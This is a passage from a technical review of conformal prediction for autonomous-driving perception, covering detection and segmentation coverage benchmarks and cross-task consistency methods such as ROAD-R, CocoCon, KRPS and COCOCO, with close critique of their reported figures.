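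Katsios and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Incorporating Structural Penalties in Multi-label Conformal Prediction*, compare whole sets of labels with those observed before. They favour sets with a similar number of labels and a small Hamming distance, which is the number of yes-or-no labels on which two sets differ. On three public data sets, the penalties reduced the size of the prediction regions by an average of 30%, 39% and 82% relative to the same method without them. Such a score does not rule out a forbidden combination that resembles an allowed one, such as a pedestrian turning, which differs from a pedestrian crossing in only two labels.

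COLEP, a method by Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *COLEP*, gives each rule a weight. A main model recognises the class of an object, and separate models recognise related properties. In their example, someone has altered the image of a speed-limit sign so that the main model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, but the shape model correctly gives "octagon" a probability of 0. A rule that stop signs are octagons, with weight w, changes the probability of "stop sign" to

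0.9 / (0.1 · e^w + 0.9)

The probability falls to 0.55 with a weight of 2 and to 0.06 with a weight of 5. COLEP calibrates these corrected probabilities, so on exchangeable data a bad rule makes the prediction sets larger but does not reduce their coverage.

COLEP is designed to withstand deliberate changes to the image, which violate exchangeability. Kang and colleagues first bound how far a change of limited size can move each model's probabilities. They carry those bounds through the rules, then derive either a larger set that preserves the coverage target or a lower coverage level that the ordinary set still achieves. They also prove that the rules give higher certified coverage than the main model alone if the property models are informative enough. COLEP returns a prediction set for the main task only, so it uses agreement between tasks as evidence but does not guarantee that the system's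 outputs agree.

Class hierarchies are a simpler kind of rule, in which each detailed label belongs to a broader category. A system can replace the set {car, bus} with the category "vehicle" without reducing coverage, because the category contains every label in the set. The two levels then always agree. But a hierarchy of agents doesn't restrict actions, and the smallest category that contains both labels in a set such as {pedestrian, car} may be "road user", which is too broad to help a planner predict what the object will do next.

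## Benchmark tests of coverage in detection and segmentation

An object detector predicts whether an object is present, what class it belongs to and where its edges are. It represents the edges as a box described by four numbers, so even a single object has several outputs. Coverage tests differ most in how they treat the prediction that an object is present. Many leave it out and calibrate only on objects the detector has already found.

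### Railway signals

*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, by Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), is an early example, a small exploratory study. They took 1,395 images from 25 videos of French railway lines and marked 2,382 light signals by hand. The detector, DiffusionDet, had already been trained on everyday photographs. They used 700 images to calibrate a margin for each side of its boxes and 395 to test the result.

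An additive margin is a fixed number of pixels, while a multiplicative margin is a fraction of the predicted box's width or height. The target was to contain the whole signal 90% of the time, so a Bonferroni split gave each of the four sides a miscoverage level of 2.5%. Coverage rose from 10.6% without margins to 92.1% with additive margins and 89.4% with multiplicative ones. The multiplicative result is slightly below the target, but chance could easily explain that in a test of this size.

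The starting figure is less bad than it sounds, because a good detector draws a tight box, and each predicted side may fall just inside or just outside the true edge. If each side independently had an even chance of falling outside, only one box in 16 would contain the whole object. But the margins that fixed this were large. The multiplicative ones added 43% to the width and 58% to the height, making the area about 2.26 times as large.

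These coverage figures count only signals that the detector found. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 signals and its enlarged boxes contain 54 of them. Coverage is then 90%, but 46 of the 100 signals are not fully inside any box. A signal counts as found only if a predicted box overlaps it enough, so the calculation also excludes the worst boxes. The choice of frames may also have improved the results, because Andéol and colleagues picked them by running a detector with a low threshold, which leaves out moments when that detector found nothing.

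A coverage test that leaves out missed objects can make a poor detector look good. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), a larger study by the same group, compared three pretrained detectors using 3,414 images from 41 videos. YOLOv5m had the lowest average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, at 0.23 against 0.45 for DiffusionDet. But the few boxes it predicted were accurate, so it needed the smallest additive margins when calibration used the worst side of each box. Its *stretch*, the square root of the ratio of the enlarged area to the original area, was 1.35, compared with 1.53 for DiffusionDet.

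### A label set first, then a box

Box errors vary by class, so it makes sense to calibrate the margins for buses on buses and those for people on people. But the system doesn't know the true class of a new object, and a wrong guess selects the wrong margins. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, deal with this by calibrating the class first:

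1. For each class, they set a softmax threshold that keeps the true label at least 99% of the time.
2. For each class, they calibrate margins for the four box coordinates so that all four intervals are right together 90% of the time. They use max-rank to account for the dependence between coordinates.
3. For a new object, the system collects every label that passes its own threshold. If none does, it keeps the top label.
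4. For each coordinate, it takes the widest margin among the classes in that set.

If the label set is {car, truck} and the left edge needs a margin of 12 pixels for cars and 20 for trucks, the system uses 20. Whenever the label set contains the true class, the margins are at least as wide as that class requires, even if the top label is wrong.

Timans and colleagues multiply the two coverage levels to get a joint guarantee for each class:

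P(label set and box are both right | class) ≥ (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.1) = 0.891

This treats the two successes as independent, on the grounds that the two calibrations are separate procedures. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) doubt that the successes are independent, because occlusion, distance and poor image quality make an object harder both to classify and to locate. They show that the product is still a valid lower bound on the probability that both succeed if the two successes are uncorrelated or positively correlated.

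The argument matters little at these levels, because the union bound gives 1 − 0.01 − 0.1 = 0.89 with no assumption about dependence, only a tenth of a percentage point less than under independence. If each step had a miscoverage level of 30%, the guarantee would be 49% assuming independence and 40% without that assumption.

Timans and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs from COCO and on two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100k. They reported results for six classes, including people and trucks, and compared four ways to choose the label set. Only class-wise thresholds and the full list of classes consistently reached both the label and box coverage targets. The class-wise sets averaged at most about four labels. The full list always contains the true class, but it gives every object the widest margins of any class.

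Label sets containing only the top label missed the true class too often. Adding labels until their softmax scores totalled 99% kept box coverage on target, but not label coverage. Timans and colleagues then rescaled the scores to make the detector more or less confident. Overconfidence lowered label coverage further, and severe underconfidence expanded the sets towards all of the detector's 80 classes. The class-wise thresholds kept their coverage throughout the rescaling.

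The 99% label target is hard to calibrate for rare classes. The COCO images contain 283 buses, and half the images went to calibration, which leaves about 140 buses, or fewer if the detector misses some. With so few examples, the 99% threshold is at best the largest calibration score, so a single unusual bus can determine it.

Ries and colleagues tried a similar two-step method on KITTI, another driving dataset, with RAPS for the labels. The label sets held 1.77 labels on average, about half as many as with APS, and contained the true label 99.85% of the time. This was an easy test, because the classifier was right more than 99% of the time. Ries and colleagues left out their two other datasets because they expected harder classification to produce large label sets and overly wide boxes. RAPS guarantees label coverage only on average over classes, so it can't support a joint guarantee for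 each class separately.

The box results are easy to misread because α applies to each coordinate, not to the whole box. At α = 0.1, the guaranteed coverage for all four coordinates together is at least 60%, and the measured coverage was 76% to 77%. At α = 0.05, the guarantee is at least 80%, and the measured coverage was 88%. A 90% guarantee for the whole box would need α = 0.025.

### Large objects get less coverage

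A fixed margin in pixels is more than enough for a distant pedestrian but may be far too small for a bus that fills half the image. Timans and colleagues tested two adaptive alternatives. One runs five detectors and makes the margin proportional to the spread of their predictions. The other trains extra outputs to predict a low and a high value for each coordinate, then calibrates how far to shift both values.

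The table gives their results on BDD100k with the Bonferroni correction, averaged over the six classes. "Small" boxes have an area of at most 32 × 32 pixels, and "large" ones more than 96 × 96.

| Margin | Small objects | Medium | Large | Overall | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 99.9% | 96.8% | 76.6% | 91.3% | 51 pixels |
| Predicted low and high values | 97.8% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 90.9% | 52 pixels |
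| Spread of five detectors | 87.4% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 64 pixels |

All three methods meet the 90% target overall, but the fixed margins fail on nearly a quarter of large objects. These failures are a concern because large boxes in driving images often mark nearby objects. The five-detector method improves coverage of large objects, but its intervals are wider on average and it requires running five detectors instead of one. None of the three methods guarantees coverage by size. A developer who needs that can set separate margins by predicted size, since the true size is unknown when the system runs.

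The spread of the detectors' predictions helps identify which boxes need wider margins, but it is a poor margin by itself. In a separate test on COCO with a 90% target, uncalibrated intervals from a five-detector ensemble contained all four box coordinates only 21% of the time. For GaussianYOLO, a detector that predicts its own uncertainty, the figure was 8%.

To avoid the extra computation of an ensemble, Ries and colleagues train one detector to predict the variance of each coordinate and scale the margins by this predicted uncertainty. They measure tightness by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the enlarged box and the true box divided by the total area the two cover. At α = 0.1 per coordinate, scaling raised IoU from 75.0% to 80.4% on KITTI and from 43.2% to 46.2% on BDD100k.

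Coverage fell at the same time, from 75% to 72% on KITTI and from 74% to 72% on BDD. It stayed far above the 60% floor on both datasets, which is consistent with the guarantee. Lower coverage alone can make boxes tighter, but the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, also improved, so the drop in coverage probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

### Conformal risk control

Requiring a box to contain every pixel of an object is strict. Conformal risk control can instead limit an average loss, such as the share of an object's area outside the predicted box. Fisher and colleagues also tried this method on their silicon crystals.

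Let λ be a setting, such as the margin, that makes the output larger as it increases. L_i(λ) is the loss on calibration image i, which must never rise as λ increases and can never exceed a known maximum B. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α. With 99 calibration images, a maximum loss of 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration losses can total at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this allows at most nine misses and gives the same threshold as ordinary conformal prediction.

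The proof again relies on exchangeability. Suppose the developers also knew the new image's loss and chose the smallest λ that kept the average of all n + 1 losses within α. This choice does not depend on the order of the images, so the new image's expected loss equals the expected average, which is at most α. The actual formula uses B in place of the unknown loss, so it never picks a smaller λ, and a larger λ cannot increase the loss.

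In their larger railway study, Andéol and colleagues used this method to count missed signals too, by computing the loss over all the signals in an image. The table compares the stretch from additive margins under three requirements, each with a 10% limit. The first uses ordinary conformal prediction and counts an image as a failure if the boxes fully cover fewer than 75% of its signals. The second limits the average share of signals not fully covered, and the third limits the average share of signal area left outside the boxes.

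| Detector | At least 75% of signals | Share of signals | Share of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, pretrained | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable |
| DETR, pretrained | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable |
| DiffusionDet, pretrained | 9.83 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 25.96 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 7.74 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

Two of the pretrained detectors cannot reach the target at any margin. When a detector predicts no box in an image that contains a signal, there is nothing to enlarge, so the loss stays at 1. Once such images use up the 10% allowance, a wider margin cannot meet the target. The developers then have to lower the detector's confidence threshold, improve the detector or accept a weaker target.

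Fine-tuned YOLOv5m reaches the target, but with a stretch of 26, which makes each side of a box roughly 26 times as long. The same detector had the smallest stretch, 1.33, when only the signals it had detected were counted. This reversal is the best evidence in these studies that coverage of detected objects can't be used to choose a detector.

The less strict losses give much smaller boxes, but an average loss of 10% could mean that every signal loses a tenth of its area, or that a tenth of the images lose all of their signal area while the rest lose none. Images with no signals count as zero loss, which lowers the average. If half the images were empty, a 10% limit would allow an average loss of 20% on the others.

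### Calibrating the confidence threshold

Lowering the confidence threshold by hand can change which boxes survive, and therefore the right box margin. But tuning the threshold and margin on the same images breaks the usual proof. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeqCRC, which calibrates both without another split of the data. It first calibrates the confidence threshold, then the box margins and label sets in parallel.

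The first step produces two confidence thresholds. The cautious threshold includes the worst-case term B from the formula above and keeps more boxes than the optimistic one, which omits B. The developers calibrate the margins and label sets with the optimistic threshold but run the system with the cautious one. The threshold they would choose if they also knew the new image's losses lies between the two. If extra boxes never increase a loss, the losses during calibration are therefore at least as high as they would be with that ideal threshold, and the losses in operation are no higher, which restores the guarantee.

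That last condition often fails because the method compares each true object with its nearest prediction, and an extra box may become the nearest one but have the wrong label. Andéol and colleagues therefore replace the box and label losses with upper bounds that never rise as more boxes are added, which makes the outputs larger. If the box and label losses each have a limit of 5%, the larger of the two losses on an image averages at most 10%.

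They ran hundreds of combinations of losses, matching rules and detectors on COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With the detector DETR and a joint limit of 10%, the best runs for the different settings had joint losses of about 8% to 10%. The best stretch was 1.06 and the best label sets held 1.04 labels, which would be excellent together. But they came from different matching rules:

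| Nearest prediction by | Boxes kept per image | Stretch | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Class | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Both | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |

Choosing the prediction closest in position may select one with a completely different class, so the label set has to grow to include the true one, while choosing the best match in class may select a box on the other side of the image. Using both criteria is a compromise, but nearly nine labels per object out of 80 is still a lot. Relaxing the joint limit to 20% reduced the combined rule's label sets to 0.91 labels on average, so some must have been empty.

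SeqCRC matches every true object to its nearest prediction, so missed objects still count in the evaluation. However, two true objects can share one prediction, and the first step's main losses depend only on the number of boxes. If an image contains a car and two pedestrians, three boxes on the car satisfy those losses even if the pedestrians have none. The later losses can penalise this, but a wide enough margin around the car's box may cover the pedestrians too.

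The method also places no limit on false alarms. In one COCO image, the detector found two zebras correctly and added a third box around both. Andéol and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent annotations, because COCO sometimes has a box around a group as well as boxes around its members. A planner that brakes for every box would need a limit on false alarms. This approach generally can't provide one, because it requires a loss that only falls as boxes are added, and the share of correct boxes can rise or fall.

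### Pixels and masks

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. A simple conformal version gives each pixel a set of all classes with a softmax score of at least 1 − λ. The loss for an image is the share of pixels whose sets omit the true class. This loss falls as λ increases and reaches zero when every set contains every class, so conformal risk control applies directly.

The 90% guarantee applies to an average over pixels, not to each pixel. Calibration treats a whole image as one example because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. The average can also stay high when a system misses a small object. If a pedestrian occupies 5,000 of an image's million pixels, missing the whole pedestrian lowers coverage for that image by only half a percentage point.

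A developer can instead measure the share of pedestrian pixels missed, and calibrate only on images that contain pedestrians. Counting images without pedestrians as zero loss would weaken the target. If one image in five had a pedestrian, a 10% limit on average loss would allow the system to miss, on average, half the pedestrian pixels in the images that had them.

Instance segmentation gives each object its own mask, the set of pixels assigned to that object, so whether the detector found the object matters again. Developers can expand a mask until it covers enough of the true one. Ries and colleagues suggest conformal risk control for masks, with a loss based on the area covered, but they tested only boxes.

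Some targets can be unreachable here for the same reason as in the railway study. Suppose missed objects leave an average loss of 12% on 999 calibration images even when every predicted mask is as large as the method allows. The lowest target the formula can meet is then (0.12 × 999 + 1)/1,000, or about 12.1%. Meeting a 10% target would require a lower confidence threshold or a better model. A program that returned its largest masks anyway would appear to have completed the calibration, but its output would have no 10% guarantee.

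### Why measured coverage lands near the target

These tests randomly split one collection of images or detections into calibration and test data. The theorems then determine the coverage, apart from chance and a few approximations, so a result near 90% mostly confirms that the program and the matching rule satisfy the proof's assumptions. The size of the boxes and label sets is more informative because the theorems don't determine it.

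Ries and colleagues used CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, to test a detector trained on BDD, and describe this as a test under distribution shift. The scenes were unfamiliar to the detector, but the margins were calibrated on 80% of the CODA predictions. Unscaled coverage was 72% on CODA and 74% on BDD, as one would expect if calibration had adjusted the margins to the new scenes. A car that meets bad weather for the first time would have no calibration data from those conditions.

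None of these tests measured whether the outputs agreed. In the two-step method of Timans and colleagues, an extra label can widen the box, but the box never removes a label. For example, "person" stays in the label set {person, bus} even if the box is four times as wide as it is tall. A rule about shapes could remove it. If every true object obeyed that rule, the 89% joint guarantee would limit contradictions to 11% of detected objects, but a person lying in the road would break the rule.

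## Benchmark tests of agreement between tasks

A researcher can use a list of rules to check whether a system's outputs agree, even without the true labels. Published tests differ in what they count as agreement. The two oldest tests covered here show how often ordinary models produce conflicting outputs, though neither involves prediction sets.

### How often detectors break the ROAD-R rules

When Giunchiglia and colleagues released the 243 ROAD-R rules in 2022, they tested six versions of the 3D-RetinaNet detector, which differed in how they combined video frames over time. They counted a label as predicted if its score exceeded a cut-off, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.9. At every cut-off, more than 90% of predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the share reached 99%. Most predictions broke about two rules.

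Some of these violations probably come from missing labels rather than conflicting ones. Two of the rules require labels rather than forbid them: every box must have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly these two rules. At a cut-off of 0.9, few labels score high enough to count, so many predictions may be empty or nearly empty.

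The detectors also produced real contradictions. At a cut-off of 0.5, all six sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green. But ROAD lists both colours as actions, so this is a conflict within one task. The 90% figure therefore does not measure how often agent, location and action labels contradict one another.

Adding a penalty for broken rules during training usually made the detectors more accurate, but it never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. Correcting the output afterwards removed every violation. A solver found the smallest set of labels to change, typically within a few milliseconds, but the changes lowered each detector's average precision by up to 0.4 points. The smallest change is not always sensible. For an empty prediction, it may be to label the object a traffic light, the only kind of agent that needs no location.

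Giunchiglia and colleagues avoided this loss by weighting the correction against changing labels that the detector usually gets right. Together with the training penalty, this correction raised the best detector's average precision from 30.8 to 31.8 out of 100. The detector's outputs then obeyed every rule, but it was still weak.

Later work on rule-based training has focused on computing requirements and accuracy. Manas and colleagues describe a method by Stoian and colleagues that cut memory use from over 100 GiB to under 25 GiB. It also improved mean average precision by up to 3.95% when only 20% of the data had labels. Such gains do not show whether the outputs break fewer rules.

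### CocoCon: one model, several readings of an image

Maharana, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models*, tested models that perform many tasks with a single network. In one example, the model Unified-IO preferred a caption about a cat eating a rabbit but answered "bird" when asked what the cat was eating.

Their benchmark, CocoCon, has 1,500 samples based on COCO photographs. For each sample, they replaced a detail of the true description with plausible alternatives, such as "laptop" for "keyboard", producing 4,789 altered versions. They then compared the probabilities a model assigned to the true and altered versions when it captioned the image and when it performed another task. A model counts as consistent if it assigns the true version a higher probability in both tasks or the altered version a higher probability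 in both. Two matching mistakes therefore count as agreement, as they did for system A.

The table gives the share of samples on which each model was consistent with its own captions, using the hardest alternative for each sample.

| Model | Answering questions | Locating objects | Generating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-IO, smallest | 28.1% | 36.3% | 49.5% |
| Unified-IO, largest | 68.7% | 65.9% | 50.8% |
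| OFA, largest | 78.8% | 68.5% | 48.3% |
| Kosmos-2 | 70.9% | 70.1% | – |
| GILL | 51.9% | – | 57.6% |

The baseline for these figures is 50%. If a model chose at random in one task, its choice would match its preference in the other task half the time, however good it was at that other task. All eight Unified-IO and OFA models scored between 48% and 52% on image generation, which is close to chance.

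Scores can fall below 50% because Maharana and colleagues choose as the hardest alternative the one to which the model assigns the highest likelihood as a caption. If a model assigns the true version a higher likelihood than the alternative in 20% of captions and 90% of questions, independently, it is consistent on only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of samples. This may be why the smallest Unified-IO model scored 28%.

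Larger models were generally more consistent, which Maharana and colleagues attribute mostly to their higher accuracy. But high accuracy on one task did not guarantee consistency across tasks. The largest Unified-IO model answered 92% of questions correctly, yet its answers agreed with its captions on only 69% of samples.

The researchers also trained a version of OFA to rank the alternatives in the same order across tasks. Its consistency rose from 80.7% to 83.8% for questions and from 64.7% to 69.5% for locations. Further training without this objective would have achieved 81.1% and 65.9% respectively, so the objective added about three points. Much stronger vision-language models have appeared since, so these percentages, like those for ROAD-R, describe an older generation of models.

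### KRPS on road scenes

Doula and colleagues tested the agreement of prediction sets on road scenes. Their method, KRPS, uses links between labels to refine the sets for agent, location and action. On the ROAD and Waymo/ROAD++ datasets, they report that it reduced uncertainty by up to 80% and increased semantic consistency by up to 30% compared with state-of-the-art conformal methods, while maintaining the coverage guarantees. Manas and colleagues explain that the reduced uncertainty means smaller prediction sets.

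Both figures are best cases, so neither indicates a typical gain. With two datasets and three tasks, there are at least six possible comparisons of set size, and more with several baselines or coverage levels. If one of the six showed an 80% reduction and the other five showed 10%, "up to 80%" would be correct even though the average was about 22%. The largest gain in consistency may also come from a different comparison than the largest reduction in set size.

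The percentage reduction in set size also depends on the baseline. Cutting a set from ten labels to two is an 80% reduction, and so is cutting one from five to one, but only the latter gives a planner a single answer. A large reduction is easier to achieve when the baseline's sets are needlessly large. The 30% increase in consistency could be relative or in percentage points. If the baseline's consistency were 60%, a relative increase would bring it to 78%, and an increase in percentage points would bring it to 90%.

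A fair comparison also requires each task's measured coverage, because "maintaining the coverage guarantees" could mean either meeting each task's original target or only meeting the lower minimum that applies after deletions.

Even so, KRPS is the more relevant test for driving because it used the three tasks that a road-scene detector performs. The result supports the claim that rules can shrink prediction sets on such data, but it does not show how much they usually shrink them.

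### COCOCO on eight datasets

Bortolotti and colleagues tested COCOCO, which keeps only the answers and concept combinations that support one another, on eight datasets. They used two kinds of neurosymbolic model, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. For each dataset, they calibrated on 20% of the test data and evaluated on the rest. They targeted 90% coverage for the answers and, separately, 90% for the concept combinations.

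Four datasets stand for the rest in the main results:

- In the chest X-rays, the concepts are symptoms that may be present or absent, and the answer is the number present.
- In the restaurant reviews, the concepts are ratings of four aspects, and a majority vote gives the overall rating.
- In RIVAL-10, the concepts are visual attributes of an object, and the answer is its class.
- In the biased digit task, the concepts are two digits and the answer is their sum, but the training data encourage the model to learn the wrong digits.

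The table shows how the lists of concept combinations change when COCOCO revises them as well as the answers, with DeepProbLog as the model. The baseline is the method by Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, which revises only the answers, so the two methods differ only in these lists. The last column is calculated from the rounded averages in the other columns.

| Dataset | Concept consistency | Combinations per list | Concept coverage | True combinations among those deleted / kept |
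|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.55 → 1.00 | 5.30 → 2.90 | 0.91 → 0.83 | 3% / 29% |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.78 → 1.00 | 75.06 → 53.49 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 0.3% / 1.6% |
| RIVAL-10 | 0.94 → 1.00 | 6.33 → 5.85 | 0.92 → 0.84 | 17% / 14% |
| Biased digits | 0.12 → 1.00 | 100 → 12.13 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.1% / 7% |

The method deletes every combination that would lower consistency, so its final score is 1.00 by design. The baseline's score is more informative. On the X-rays, nearly half the combinations in an average baseline list led to an answer the system had already ruled out.

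The smaller lists and higher consistency are also largely the same result. If 55% of the 5.30 combinations are consistent, deleting the others leaves about 2.9, which matches the measured size. This estimate is approximate because consistency is an average over images, but it is also close for RIVAL-10 and the digits.

Consistency alone is easy to achieve. DeepProbLog's ordinary single predictions also scored 1.00 for consistency on all four datasets, although all the predicted concepts were correct for only 13% to 47% of inputs.

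### What the smaller lists cost

On the X-rays, concept coverage fell from 91% to 83%. COCOCO deletes the true combination of concepts from the concept list when the answer set misses the true answer. If the answer set missed 10% of the time, independently of the concept list, coverage would fall to 0.91 × 0.90 = 82%. The measured 83% is close to this, which suggests that the concept list and the answer set seldom failed on the same X-rays.

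Bortolotti and colleagues write that COCOCO consistently attains its target coverage. It does meet the 80% floor that two 90% targets guarantee, but its concept coverage is below 90% on three of the four datasets. Part of the reduction in list size therefore comes with lower coverage. The baseline could also produce shorter lists if it calibrated the concepts at 83%, so comparing the two methods at equal coverage would better measure what the rules contribute.

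The last column of the table shows how well the deletions were targeted. On the X-rays, COCOCO deleted an average of 2.4 combinations per image, and only about one in 30 was true. On RIVAL-10, it deleted an average of about half a combination per image. Roughly one in six of those was true, compared with about one in seven of the combinations it kept, so its deletions were slightly worse than random. The baseline's lists were already 94% consistent on RIVAL-10, so the rules had few wrong combinations to remove.

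The largest improvement, on the digit task, came from applying the rules to the answer set alone. The calibrated concept list contained all 100 possible digit pairs for every input, so it contributed no information. COCOCO kept every pair that added up to one of the sums in the answer set. Calibrating only the sums and then listing their pairs would have given the same output. The rules were useful because they replaced an uninformative list, but the resulting 12 pairs reflect arithmetic rather than what the model recognised in the image.

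On the restaurant reviews, COCOCO's lists still contain 53 combinations on average, too many for a person to consider. The average also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 26.

RIVAL-10 was supposed to show how coverage falls when rules are incomplete. Some classes, such as dogs and horses, share the same attributes, so Bortolotti and colleagues put deduction's success rate at 80% when the concept list is right. This lowers the floor for answer coverage to 62%. COCOCO's measured answer coverage was 89%, which is above this floor but too high to be consistent with the 80% figure. With the true concepts in 92% of the lists, deduction could recover the true class for at most 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 = 82% of images, and the revised answer set cannot include the true class more often than deduction does.

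The 80% probably describes the model's single guess, which has to choose between "dog" and "horse" and was right 80% of the time. If the program kept both classes when it worked with sets, the incomplete rules did not reduce its coverage, and the experiment provides little evidence of how fast coverage falls when incomplete rules do reduce it.

### Limits on list size, and on driving data

On chest X-rays, COCOCO* was limited to two answers and five concept combinations per output. Its outputs averaged 1.80 answers and 3.57 combinations, with coverage of 91% for answers and 89% for combinations. Ordinary COCOCO had lower coverage, at 88% and 83%, with slightly smaller sets that averaged 1.60 answers and 2.90 combinations.

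In these tests, Bortolotti and colleagues found that COCOCO took at most 1.5 times as long as the underlying model. However, they name BDD-OIA, a driving dataset, as a case where the number of concept combinations becomes a bottleneck.

None of the four main datasets consists of road scenes. RIVAL-10 is closest in content, with photographs of objects, including cars and trucks, and their visible attributes. The X-ray labels are structured more like ROAD's yes-or-no labels, since a patient can have several symptoms at once. But in both datasets the concepts are supposed to determine the answer. A car's location does not determine whether it will turn, so traffic rules would usually exclude fewer combinations than the rule that symptoms must add up to a given total. The reductions in set size on X-rays and digits therefore poorly predict what COCOCO would achieve on ROAD.

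### What each consistency score counts

When a system gives a single answer instead of a set of candidates, the three meanings of agreement are equivalent, because there is only one combination to check. ROAD-R checks one complete list of labels per box, which may include several actions, and CocoCon compares one preference per task. Neither method applies directly to prediction sets. An action set containing "red" and "green" means that the light is one or the other, but a ROAD-R check would treat both as present and report a violation.

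The concept score in Bortolotti and colleagues measures support. For each input, it is the share of listed combinations whose answer appears in the answer set:

consistency = supported combinations / all listed combinations

The reported figure is the average over all inputs. In the earlier digit example, the answer set was {11, 12} and two of the four listed pairs summed to 11, so the score was 0.5. Deleting the other two pairs raised the score to 1.

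The score can be 1 even when the answers and pairs are not fully consistent. If the answers are 9 and 11 and the listed pairs are (3, 6) and (3, 8), the score is 1, but the pair adds up to the answer in only two of the four possible combinations. A score that measured full consistency would be 0.5.

In an outright contradiction, no listed combination matches any answer, so COCOCO deletes everything and the formula gives the empty list a score of 0. An average of 1.00 therefore implies that such contradictions were very rare in these tests, provided that the program followed the published formula.

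KRPS refines each set according to labels already chosen for another task, which hints that it produces support rather than full consistency. A 30% increase in "semantic consistency" could refer to supported labels, allowed combinations or scenes without a contradiction, and these measures can give very different percentages for the same output.

The two sets of results cannot be used to rank the methods, because they come from different data, models and rules. The possible gain also depends on how inconsistent the baseline was. COCOCO raised the score on X-rays from 0.55 to 1.00, an increase of 45 percentage points, or 82% in relative terms. On RIVAL-10, it could gain only six points because the baseline already scored 0.94.

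A direct comparison would run both methods on ROAD with the same detector, the same rules and equal joint coverage, and count contradictions, unsupported labels and forbidden combinations separately. COCOCO would first need to be adapted to tasks that do not determine each other.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either method. The account of KRPS by Manas and colleagues repeats the original figures without adding a new test. Replication should be feasible because Doula and colleagues used public datasets and deposited their code in May 2025, although the deposit does not include the data. The COCOCO preprint is dated 29 September 2026, so other groups have had little time to test it.

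## Tests under changed conditions, with planners and with drivers

The benchmark tests randomly split one dataset into calibration and test data, but a vehicle is calibrated first and then drives, often in weather or on streets that its calibration data do not include. Its decisions also affect what its cameras record next.

### How exchangeability fails

Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a random split of frames gives only weak evidence about road users the camera has not filmed yet.

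One remedy is to treat each run as a single example and score it by its worst frame. The dependence between frames then no longer matters, but there are far fewer examples. A 95% guarantee for whole runs needs at least 19 calibration runs, so ROAD's 22 videos would barely be enough.

Whole runs are exchangeable only if the conditions, including the planner, stay the same. In *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, Suganda and Hu (2026) studied robots that use a camera to follow a leader. The position error grows as the leader nears the edge of the camera's view. A controller that lets the leader drift towards the edge therefore causes larger errors than one that keeps it in the centre, even with the same camera and network. Suganda and Hu assume that calibration and test runs share the same controller, perception software, kind of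 environment and distribution of starting positions.

This makes calibration circular, because the planner needs a threshold before it can drive, but the threshold is valid only for runs that the same planner has driven. Developers can collect runs with a provisional threshold, but the final one may change the driving again.

### Why several tasks can fail together

When the heads share a backbone, fog that distorts its features for a distant pedestrian can mislead the agent, location and action heads together.

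Suppose each task's coverage falls from 90% in clear weather to 70% in fog. Joint coverage in fog is then 70% if the three tasks always miss on the same boxes, and 10% if no two miss on the same box. Shared failures therefore leave joint coverage higher, but they are harder to detect because wrong labels on the same box can still satisfy the rules.

A change in conditions can also alter the dependence between tasks. Suppose each of three tasks misses 10% of boxes during calibration, and all three miss the same boxes, so a worst-task threshold gives 90% joint coverage. If each task still misses 10% on a new street, but no two miss the same box, joint coverage falls to 70%. Testing each task separately would not reveal this drop. A Bonferroni split would keep its guarantee, because the union bound depends only on the separate miss rates.

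### Degraded camera and lidar input

In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) tested one classification task at a time under rain, fog, snow and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. The photographs came from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and 3D point clouds from ModelNet40 stood in for lidar data.

Their method has two thresholds. The first is an ordinary conformal threshold with a 90% target. The second determines when the system should abstain, and they choose it to reject as many unreliable predictions as possible while rejecting few reliable ones. The table shows results from the mildest to the most severe level.

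| Data and change | Coverage | Labels per set | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, motion blur | 92% → 77% | 2.8 → 5.8 | 27% → 58% |
| ImageNet, fog | 90% → 91% | 9.5 → 15.2 | 50% → 54% |
| ImageNet, rain | 89% → 83% | 11.7 → 21.1 | 53% → 63% |
| ModelNet40, rain | 92% → 75% | 1.2 → 2.3 | 15% → 46% |
| ModelNet40, fog | 92% → 70% | 1.2 → 2.1 | 14% → 25% |

The prediction sets grow although the threshold stays fixed. A degraded image usually makes the softmax scores more even, so more labels pass the threshold. On ImageNet in fog, the larger sets kept coverage at 90%, but in most other cases coverage still fell below 90%.

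The abstract is more favourable, reporting coverage above 90% overall and above 84.5% for lidar. It also says that abstention rose from 13.5% to 63.4% as severity increased, but the first figure comes from ModelNet40 and the second from ImageNet, so no single system showed that increase.

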